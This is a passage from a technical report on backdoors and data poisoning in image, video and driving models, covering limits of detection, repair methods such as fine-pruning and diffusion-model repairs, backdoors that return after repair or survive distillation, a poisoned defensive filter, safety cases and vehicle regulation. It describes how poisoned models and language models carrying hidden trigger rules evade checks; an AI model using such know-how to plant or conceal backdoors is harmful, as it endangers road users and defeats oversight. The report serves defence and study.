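Their backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. On a road, that could mean the same prediction with and without a rider. But the backdoor requires a frozen random first layer, which the models in the three driving cases are not known to have, and the trainer has to tamper with that layer's random numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as those the key provides.

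Since these attacks rely on the trainer's choice of random numbers, the developer can take that choice away. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the developer supply the random numbers and check that the trainer used them. Choi and colleagues' method for verifying training records similarly limits the trainer's choice by deriving most of the random seed from the training data.

### Can poisoned data hide a secret rule?

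An attacker who controls only the data has much less room to hide a backdoor with cryptography. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on labelled examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn to recognise the triggers too. The attacker therefore cannot use labels to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn.

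Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker trained the models to give a fixed hostile reply to some of them. In one version, the reply depended on whether the number at one secret position was in the upper half of its range. After training with 10,000 triggers, the models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction of it was 85% to 93% accurate. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. The models memorised many of their training examples, but on new examples both they and the defender were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

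The reasoning holds for any type of network, even if the attacker puts triggers into the training inputs. It should therefore apply, at least roughly, to altered rain-removal pairs and driving clips, where the second image or the later frames serve as the label. It does not apply to the sign generator, because that attacker also changed the training procedure.

The labelled examples are hard to get. Kaneko obtained some through trigger inversion, without knowing the rule. When the trigger consisted of one or two pieces of text, this worked as well as having the true labels. With up to eight pieces, it needed somewhat more examples. With ten pieces, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

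For a poisoned world model, the examples would be clips in which the rider vanishes and similar clips in which nothing goes wrong. After an incident, Kaneko's result gives the company good reason to collect such clips from its fleet and train a network to predict the disappearances, which could reveal that yellow clothing is the cue. Before deployment, the company has no fleet recordings of the fault, so it has to produce the examples by guessing which objects to include in the model's input.

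## Repairing a model that may be poisoned

A developer who suspects a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. Repair means changing the model to remove the planted behaviour and keep the useful behaviour. It is separate from detection, so a developer can attempt it without knowing whether the model is poisoned. For some repair methods, the developer must first recover the trigger by trigger inversion, while others work on any suspect model.

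*LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a study of classifiers, uses both approaches. If the search recovers a compact trigger, a program stamps it onto clean pictures and trains a small add-on to the network to give the pictures' true labels. This was possible in about 71% of settings. If the trigger covers the whole picture, the program has nothing compact to stamp, so it briefly trains the network on clean data instead.

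### Fine-pruning and the black traffic light

Fine-pruning needs no trigger. It assumes that a backdoor occupies neurons that are almost idle on clean inputs, and it has four steps:

1. The developer collects examples that someone has verified as clean.
2. A program runs all $N$ examples through the network and records the average activation of each neuron $j$, $\bar a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |a_j(x_i)|$.
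3. It removes the neurons with the lowest averages, a few at a time, until the quality of the output starts to suffer.
4. It trains the remaining network on the clean examples to recover the lost quality and overwrite what is left of the backdoor.

Ding and colleagues tried fine-pruning on their poisoned rain-removal network. SSIM and PSNR both fell as they removed up to roughly 30% of the neurons, and they could not erase the planted behaviour without damaging the rain removal. The repaired network turned red lights black instead of green. They show four example images but give no rate, so it is unclear how often this happened. Fine-pruning also took much more computation than it does for a classifier.

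Lower image quality affects every rainy journey, so the repair replaces a rare failure with a small but constant one. A detector may classify a black lamp as switched off or miss the light entirely, and a planner that receives no red-light detection may drive on. A test that counted only red lights turning green would still give this network an attack success rate of zero.

Results on other image models are similar. In *AS-FIBA* (2024), a network that restores blurred faces seemed unharmed until about 60% of its neurons were removed, and it failed completely at 70% to 80%. The score used was lenient, since it counted a face as restored if it was closer to the sharp original than to a copy shrunk to a tenth of the size. In *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024), a backdoor survived the removal of half the channels in one layer, although the quality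 of clean images dropped. Pruning and fine-tuning also failed to repair the object detector in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), whose average precision on poisoned images stayed below 15%.

A likely reason is that a restoration network has to redraw the whole scene, so few of its neurons are idle. Pruning would also miss an always-on fault that turns red lights green, because the neurons responsible are active whenever a clean picture contains a red light. The final training step might correct the fault, but only if the clean pairs include enough red lights that stay red.

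### Repairs for diffusion models

An and colleagues repair a diffusion model by training it against the trigger $\tau$ that their search recovers. They keep a frozen copy $M_f$ of the poisoned model and adjust the working copy $M_\theta$ to reduce three terms:

$$\text{Loss} = \|M_\theta(\varepsilon+\tau) - M_f(\varepsilon)\| + \|M_\theta(\varepsilon) - M_f(\varepsilon)\| + L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term trains the model to treat noise with the trigger like noise without it. The second preserves the model's normal behaviour, and the third, $L_{\text{clean}}$, is the ordinary training loss on clean pictures. The first two terms disabled the true trigger within 20 updates, but the search then found another trigger that still produced the planted picture. Training much longer with only those two terms could have damaged the model, so An and colleagues added the third.

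The method needs either 10% of the original training data or an equal number of images generated by the model. It reduced the attack success rate by 99% on average and raised FID by about 3%. In one comparison, fine-tuning on clean data alone left the attack success rate near 100%, while the full method reduced it to zero within five passes through the data.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, combine a recovered trigger with pruning. Their program estimates how much each channel, a group of weights that produces one feature map, matters for clean generation and for triggered generation. For channel $i$ with weights $\theta_{ik}$, the estimate is

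$$I_i = \sum_k \Big|\theta_{ik}\sum_t \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta_{ik}}\Big|$$

where $L_t$ is the loss at step $t$. This approximates how much the loss would change if the channel disappeared. The program removes the channels that matter much more with the trigger than without it, then fine-tunes the model on 3,000 to 6,000 of its own pictures, with the unpruned model as a reference.

Diff-Cleanse eliminated the backdoor by removing 1% to 2% of the channels. An older pruning method, which removes the channels that matter least for clean pictures, generally had to remove 7% to 13% to do the same. FID rose by 2.8 to 4.1 points with Diff-Cleanse and by 4.4 to 8.5 with the older method. Diff-Cleanse worked even when the recovered trigger activated the backdoor only weakly, and when the attacker had trained the model to make the relevant channels less conspicuous.

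How the program removes the channels also matters. When Jiang and colleagues set trigger-sensitive channels to zero but left the network's structure intact, the backdoor changed instead of disappearing, and the planted picture began to appear without the trigger. As with the black traffic light, the repair replaced one fault with another.

Both teams tested the same three attacks, BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, which add a pattern to the starting noise. Their models generated small photographs, faces or, in some of Jiang and colleagues' tests, handwritten digits. The attacks usually made the model produce one fixed picture, which is a much larger change than a recoloured lamp.

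Neither method suits the sign generator, which marks some of its signs even without a trigger. Both methods treat the model's behaviour on ordinary noise as clean, so they would tend to preserve the marks. Fine-tuning on the generator's own pictures would tend to preserve them too. The developer would need real photographs and a trusted reference model to remove the marks.

### Has anyone repaired a driving model?

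The 2019 fine-pruning experiment appears to be the only published repair test on a poisoned driving model. Shuai and colleagues leave repair of their world model to future research. *BadSR* calls the use of such defences on super-resolution networks underexplored.

Most newer work on generative models concerns text-to-image generation. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) trains a model to forget trigger words. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) compares the model's internal representations of clean and triggered images and corrects the regions where they differ, so the defender needs examples of both. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks nine attacks and four defences for diffusion models but leaves video to future work.

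Their measurements also suggest that pruning may not transfer easily between types of model. In a poisoned model that generates pictures from noise alone, a few neurons responded far more strongly to the trigger early in generation. In a text-to-image model, the differences were initially spread more evenly across neurons, so it would be harder to choose which to remove.

Driving simulators complicate repair further because they respond to the car's actions. *BadAction* (2026) studies backdoors in interactive video models and notes that recent defences for diffusion models examine images or text but not control signals. A repair that searches only for visual triggers could miss a steering movement used as a trigger.

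### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the correct output is $y = 2x + 1$ for inputs from 0 to 10, and an attacker has changed the model's output at $x = 10$ from 21 to 0. Instead of using that output, the defender runs the model on two random inputs, say 2 and 4, and gets 5 and 9. The straight line through these points gives 21 at $x = 10$. The output for one of the random inputs may also be wrong, so the defender repeats the calculation with other inputs and takes the median of the results.

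The proof holds however the attacker built the backdoor, provided the model is accurate on most inputs and the true answers follow a suitable pattern. The result is then nearly the same as the answer of a clean model chosen independently of the attacker. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a small random sample and doesn't need to see its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for true answers that are close to one of three kinds of function:

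- For linear functions, the method corrects one answer at a time. It needs no new labelled data, and the number of questions to the model does not grow with the number of input values.
- For polynomial functions, it also corrects single answers, but errors grow quickly with the degree of the polynomial.
- For "Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs, it produces a complete clean model. These include rules that depend on only a few inputs and shallow decision trees.

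Nobody knows of such a pattern relating a rainy street to a dry one, or past video to future video. Even a linear task would be impractical at this size. With $n$ input values, the basic method requires the suspect model to be $20n$ times as accurate as the final answer. For a frame with 2.7 million colour values, an answer accurate to within 10 brightness levels would require a model accurate to about 0.0000002 levels. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

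Averaging the model's output over slightly altered copies of the same frame is no substitute, because an attacker can corrupt the answers for all similar inputs. In the world-model case, every altered copy would still show the yellow rider.

### Does a low attack success rate show that the backdoor is gone?

A developer who puts a repaired model into service because the known trigger no longer works is relying on three assumptions:

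1. The test counts every harmful form of the planted behaviour.
2. No other trigger activates the behaviour.
3. The network has lost the behaviour and has not merely stopped showing it.

The black traffic light is a counterexample to the assumption about harm. The assumption about other triggers failed in An and colleagues' first repair, where their search found a second trigger after the original had stopped working. It also failed in a study of document search. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a defence in which the defender plants a trigger of their own and then trains it away, hoping to remove the attacker's as well. The success rate of the defender's trigger fell from 100% to zero, but the attacker's backdoor persisted. This defence was designed for images, however, and a better adaptation to document search might work.

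In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether repaired classifiers had really lost their backdoors. They briefly retrained each one on 1,000 pictures, a few of which contained the trigger. The attack success rate returned to an average of about 82% in models repaired by a leading pruning method and about 85% in models repaired by a leading fine-tuning method. Clean models did not learn the backdoor from the same training, so the repaired ones must have retained some of it. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without retraining the repaired models, by adding faint, calculated patterns to the input.

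Repaired language models can also relearn an attack from a few poisoned examples. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), the attack success rate of a repaired add-on rose from 0% to 100% after one pass over five poisoned examples, while that of an unpoisoned add-on stayed at 0%. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), the attack success rate of repaired models that process both images and text became high again after 50 poisoned samples, although the paper's own repair method slowed the return considerably.

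An attacker cannot normally retrain a company's model, but the company retrains it regularly on new recordings. A few poisoned clips among those recordings might be enough to restore a backdoor that a repair had removed, even if they would be too few to plant a new one.

Some repairs last. The method in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) kept the attack success rate after attempted reactivation to 12.5% on average across ten attacks on an image classifier. Min and colleagues got good results by retraining on pictures with the exact trigger and correct labels. If an incident revealed the yellow rider as the trigger, a company could similarly retrain its world model on clips in which such riders remain visible in the later frames. This seems the most promising repair for that case, though it is untested and requires knowing the trigger.

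The developer also has to check what the repair has damaged. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that repair can particularly harm performance on the class the attacker targeted, a loss that average accuracy may hide. The developer therefore needs separate scores for riders, red lights and other safety-critical objects.

### Retraining from authenticated data

A company can instead discard the model and train a new one on data with a verified origin. For the small image generators in *Diff-Cleanse*, training from scratch took between 18 and 51 hours on one processor. The repair, including the trigger search and fine-tuning, took 42 to 50 minutes, or about 2% to 4% of the training time. A large driving simulator would take far longer to retrain, and the company might also have to replace data it could no longer trust.

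Retraining does not always have to start from the beginning. In the world-model case, the poison entered during fine-tuning, so the developer could return to the public checkpoint, if it is trustworthy, and repeat only that stage with clean clips. Twenty passes over 28,130 records, at 64 records per step, would take about 8,800 steps on the eight processors that Shuai and colleagues used. A company that had downloaded an already poisoned model would need a different starting point.

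Retraining costs more than repair, but it lets the developer argue that the model never had an opportunity to learn the planted behaviour, whereas after a repair they can show only that the triggers they tried no longer work. The argument from retraining is stronger because it does not require knowledge of the trigger. However, it depends on the training data being clean, and staged scenes and insiders' edits can pass authentication. Retraining also does not remove ordinary errors, since even the clean world model lost some riders.

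Developers should not use the suspect model to train its replacement. They often train a new model to imitate an old one, a method called distillation. This can pass on a backdoor even when the pictures used are clean, although many expect it to remove the backdoor. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a classifier backdoor around patterns that occur naturally in clean pictures, and its success rate stayed above 96% after distillation. A company that retrains its driving software should therefore also discard any labels, synthetic scenes or suggested actions produced by the suspect model.

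The developer also has to retrain any model that learned from the poisoned one's output, such as the sign classifier. In the world-model case, the planner learned to use the poisoned model's internal representation, so after repairing or replacing that model, the developer would have to retest the planner and probably retrain it.

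## Combining the defences in a vehicle's safety case

Provenance, screening, monitoring, testing and repair all miss some poisoned models, so a company that uses a generative model has to combine several of them and explain why the combination is good enough. It does this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Each claim in the argument rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence such as test results or design documents. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the United Nations' draft rules for automated driving.

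### What can the case claim about poisoning?

None of these defences can establish that a model has no backdoor, which would be the most reassuring claim to include in a safety case. Developers can more easily show that they applied every recommended defence, but that does not establish whether the car is safe.

A claim about consequences is more useful. For the rain-removal network, it might be that a false restored image cannot by itself make the car enter a junction against a red light. That claim rests on four narrower ones:

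1. The software reads the light's colour from the raw image as well as from the restored one.
2. The car stops at the line if the raw image shows red, whatever the restored image shows.
3. If the raw image does not show the colour clearly, the car treats it as unknown.
4. The software that enforces these rules does not depend on the network.

A developer can test this without knowing the trigger by replacing the network's output with frames in which red lamps have turned green, and counting how often the car would drive on. If it never does so in 3,000 independent trials, the true rate for such faults is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The developer still has to think of which faults to insert. A lamp that changes colour is an obvious choice, but the faint patterns in *I2I Backdoor*, which make detectors report objects that are not there, are easier to overlook.

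Such a claim is harder to make about a model that never enters the car. If a classifier has learned from the sign generator's images to misread marked signs, the fault is in the classifier, and the car has no uncorrupted version of the classifier's output. The company would have to show that something else, such as a map of known stop signs, can override the classifier.

### Do the layers fail independently?

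The simplest argument for combining defences is that an attack succeeds only if every layer misses it. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would then together miss $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, or 0.1%. This argument has four premises:

1. Every layer has a chance to detect the attack.
2. The miss rates measured in tests also hold for real attacks.
3. The layers fail independently of each other.
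4. Nobody has tampered with the layers themselves.

In the sign-generator case, the attacker publishes a finished model, so its signature is valid and the developer has no training data to screen. If the three layers are provenance, data screening and output checks, only the output checks can detect the poisoning, and the combined miss rate is theirs alone, 10%.

The miss rates measured in tests may not hold for real attacks either, as Elijah's much weaker results in later comparisons suggest.

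Independence is the premise that makes the result so small. If $M_i$ means that layer $i$ misses the attack, the correct formula is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

and the last two factors equal 10% only if a miss by one layer makes a miss by the others no more likely. Suppose all three layers share a blind spot that covers 1% of attacks, and fail independently on the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss about 1.07%, more than ten times the independent figure. If the blind spot covers 5% of attacks, they miss 5%. If they all miss exactly the same attacks, they miss 10%, and two of the three layers add nothing.

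Even that 10% is an average over the attacks in a test. An attacker who knows which attacks all the defences miss can use only those, and then every attack gets through.

Companies can easily give several defences the same blind spot by accident. If the same object detector screens the training pairs and monitors the car, and it reports traffic lights without their colours, both layers will miss every red light that turns green. A staged scene passes both a signature check and a search for edited frames because nobody has edited anything. A component that only uses the poisoned model's output does not count as another layer of defence. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that faults in perception rarely stay there, because planning and control act on its output and combining several sensors can amplify them.

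A company can partly measure whether its layers share weaknesses by running them all on the same planted attacks. If the three layers failed independently, about one attack in 1,000 would get past all of them, so ten would be clear evidence of a shared weakness. Nobody appears to have published such a count for a driving model, and the count would not cover attacks the company had not thought of.

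### A defence that is itself poisoned

The remaining premise, that the defences are sound, can also be false. Some developers place a diffusion model in front of a classifier as a filter. It adds a little noise to each picture and then removes it, which also removes faint hostile patterns. In *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues poisoned such a filter. Their attack, DIFF2, trains it to leave intact one particular pattern that can mislead many classifiers by itself.

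The results below are for small everyday photographs, with a ResNet-50 classifier behind the filter.

| Measurement | Clean filter | Poisoned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy on pictures with other hostile patterns | 86.3% | 84.5% |
| Pictures with the trigger that the classifier gets wrong | 11.6% | 81.7% |

Without a filter, the pattern misled a ResNet-50 82.1% of the time, so the poisoned filter gave practically no protection against it. Even a careful developer who tested the filter on both ordinary and hostile pictures would have seen hardly any difference.

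The attacker can compromise the filter without supplying it. Li and colleagues only added poisoned pictures to the data a user used to fine-tune a clean filter. The classifier then got 41.5% of the triggered pictures wrong when 0.3% of the data was poisoned, and 74.9% when 1% was poisoned.

The study also gives some evidence that defences can seem independent only because the attacker has not yet taken all of them into account. Li and colleagues put a second defence behind the poisoned filter, a ResNet-50 classifier hardened by training on hostile pictures. It misclassified 22.2% of the triggered pictures, barely more than the 19.8% of ordinary pictures it misclassified anyway, so it seemed to have stopped the attack. But when they used another hardened classifier to design a stronger trigger pattern, the error rose to 49.5%.

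DIFF2 was not a driving attack. Its trigger covered the whole picture, and an attacker would struggle to lay such a pattern over everything a car's camera sees. When the trigger covered only a quarter of the area, the success rate fell to about 10%. The attack did work on larger photographs, where a ResNet-50 misclassified 74.2% of the triggered pictures. Li and colleagues also found a test that separated ten clean filters from ten poisoned ones without error, but it relies on the trigger misleading a classifier by itself, which a yellow rider does not do.

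A safety case needs the same evidence of origin and training for a learned monitor as for the model it monitors. A fixed rule that compares the red and green channels of a lamp is cruder than a neural network, but it is a better choice for the final check before the car moves because it has no training data to poison.

### Limiting the harm without finding the poison

Some designs limit the effects of a false output even if nobody has noticed that the model is poisoned. Each has drawbacks, but published evidence on them for poisoned driving models is lacking, so the figures below are only examples.

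Keeping the raw camera path means running the detector on both the raw and the restored image and sending both results to the planner. This roughly doubles the computing needed for detection, and heavy rain makes the raw result less reliable. Some cars also have no suitable place to compare the two results. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a Japanese paper of October 2026 on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Such a system may not produce a list of objects that software could compare, so an independent check has to examine the trajectory the model proposes.

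**Preserving hazards.** Under this rule, a generated image may add a hazard but never remove one that the car has seen elsewhere. Let $H$ be the hazards and $P$ the permissions, such as green lights, found in an image. For a raw image $I$ and a restoration network $G$:

$$\text{hazards} = H(I) \cup H(G(I)), \qquad \text{permissions} = P(I) \cap P(G(I))$$

The car responds to a hazard in either image but accepts a green light only if both images show it. It also responds to hazards from lidar, radar and maps, so it would still obey a stop sign on the map if a poisoned classifier misread the real one. In the world-model case, a rider in the latest camera frame would remain a hazard until the sensors, rather than the prediction, showed that the rider had gone. The planner works from the world model's internal representation, so the rule has to check the planner's output and reject any path that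 crosses the rider's likely position.

The rule can cause needless braking. If the raw image produces two phantom objects an hour and the restored image produces one more, the car may have to respond to three. Without the rule, the network might have removed the phantoms that raindrops cause. An attacker can also exploit the rule, because a trigger that makes the network draw a false pedestrian makes the car brake, perhaps with a lorry close behind. The car could slow down gently until radar or lidar confirms the object, which reduces this danger but uses up some of the stopping distance if the pedestrian is real.

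A rough calculation shows how much needless braking might be acceptable. Suppose one needless braking in 100,000 injures someone, a poisoned model meets its trigger once in 1,000 hours, and one such encounter in ten injures someone. If the model is certainly poisoned, the rule prevents more injuries than it causes when there are fewer than 10 needless brakings an hour. If the chance of poisoning is only 1%, the limit is one in 10 hours. The rule also catches ordinary mistakes, such as the riders that the clean world model lost, so the true limit should be higher.

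A second model from a separate supply chain is unlikely to contain the same backdoor as the first if it learned from different data. The poisoned world model lost the yellow rider in 92.5% of clips, and a clean one loses the rider in 18.8%. If the car runs both and treats the rider as present whenever either model predicts one, it loses the rider only when both models do. That happens in at least 11.3% of clips, because the two rates add up to 111.3%, and in at most 18.8%. The second model therefore adds protection, but its ordinary accuracy limits how much.

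The supply chains must also actually be separate, because two suppliers may have started from the same public checkpoint or used the same labelling model. Using different architectures gives only limited protection. Li and colleagues designed their pattern on one network, and it misled three broadly similar networks 78% to 79% of the time, but a vision transformer, which works quite differently, only 35.4% of the time. When they included a transformer in the design, the transformer figure rose to 57.3%. The company also pays for two models and the computing to run both, and when the models disagree, their outputs don't show which one is wrong.

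If alarms increase after an update, the company can roll its cars back to the previous version. This is quick and does not require finding the trigger. But the old version still has its old faults, and it may contain the same backdoor if the poison entered earlier. An attacker could also use a rollback to reinstall a version with a known weakness, so the car should accept one only with a fresh signature from the company. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates and the systems that manage them, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

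If the car can no longer rely on its view of the road, it can pull over or stop in its lane. It has to plan this manoeuvre without the suspect model, because the model's prediction may omit a rider in the car's path. Stopping is also dangerous in a tunnel or on a level crossing, and a trigger on a busy street could halt many cars of the same fleet at once. UN delegates call the state after such a stop a mitigated risk condition. A British paper of September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists open questions, including how to define this condition, how to assess its risk and what the system must do afterwards.

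### What the rules require in late 2026

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components). But this article does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, whose designs an authority has approved before sale.

Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in cars because the EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies only a short list of other provisions to high-risk AI in products covered by one group of EU laws. The Act's *Annex I* places the regulation on vehicle safety in that group. Parliament and the member states amended Article 2 in July 2026, but the earlier wording, which ETO AGORA reproduces, also left out Article 15. An AI system in a car can therefore count as high-risk although, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains, only certain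 provisions of the Act apply to it directly.

Article 15 can still affect cars indirectly. *Article 109* of the EU AI Act obliges the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, though not to impose them, when it adopts detailed vehicle safety rules on AI systems that are safety components. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains such rules, but the Commission adopted it about two years before the AI Act entered into force.

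The 2026 amendment may narrow this route further. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A supplier might therefore argue that its rain-removal network only improves the picture and has no safety function.

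UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on vehicle cybersecurity, applies to type-approved vehicles in the countries that use it, but it only implies a duty to deal with poisoning. Its requirements do not mention training data. They oblige the manufacturer to manage risks from suppliers, to carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that includes any relevant risk beyond the listed threats, to test its security measures before approval, and to report on attacks at least once a year. A downloaded world model is a risk from a supplier, and a poisoned one is clearly a relevant risk. The regulation's list of threats includes "backdoors", but there the word means a hidden way into a server.

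The approval authority checks documents and tests a sample of the security measures, focusing on the risks rated high in the assessment. If a manufacturer rated poisoning as a low risk, the authority might never test for it. The regulation also requires vehicles to keep data that helps investigators analyse an attack. For a restoration network, that data would have to include some raw frames, because the restored frames would show only the green light.

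The UN's new rules for automated driving give the safety case legal weight. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved them in June 2026 as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. One of the two texts, a global technical regulation, takes effect through national law. Each signatory is expected to begin adopting all or part of it, according to the US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026). The other text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's approvals and was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

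Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case that has to support the claim that the system is free from unreasonable risk. That claim implicitly covers poisoning. This approach suits the problem fairly well because no fixed test can include every trigger, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how hard the assessor questions the safety case.

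Two ISO standards are also relevant, though neither is law. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when low sun dazzles a camera. Cybersecurity threats are left to other standards, so ISO 21448 is more useful for addressing the ordinary errors of an unpoisoned model than for addressing an attack. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including unsafe outputs from AI components, so it includes the effects of poisoning at least by implication.

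Approval authorities may find such arguments difficult to judge. According to the proposal for a UN working group on AI in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, they lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. In January 2026 the group reported progress on definitions and a collection of use cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). In October the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system alongside their existing ones for cybersecurity and software updates. This management system would cover both the data and the model, from development to use on the road. Auditors could then ask where a world model's training clips came from, but the proposal would regulate the company's processes and would not require a technical test of the model.
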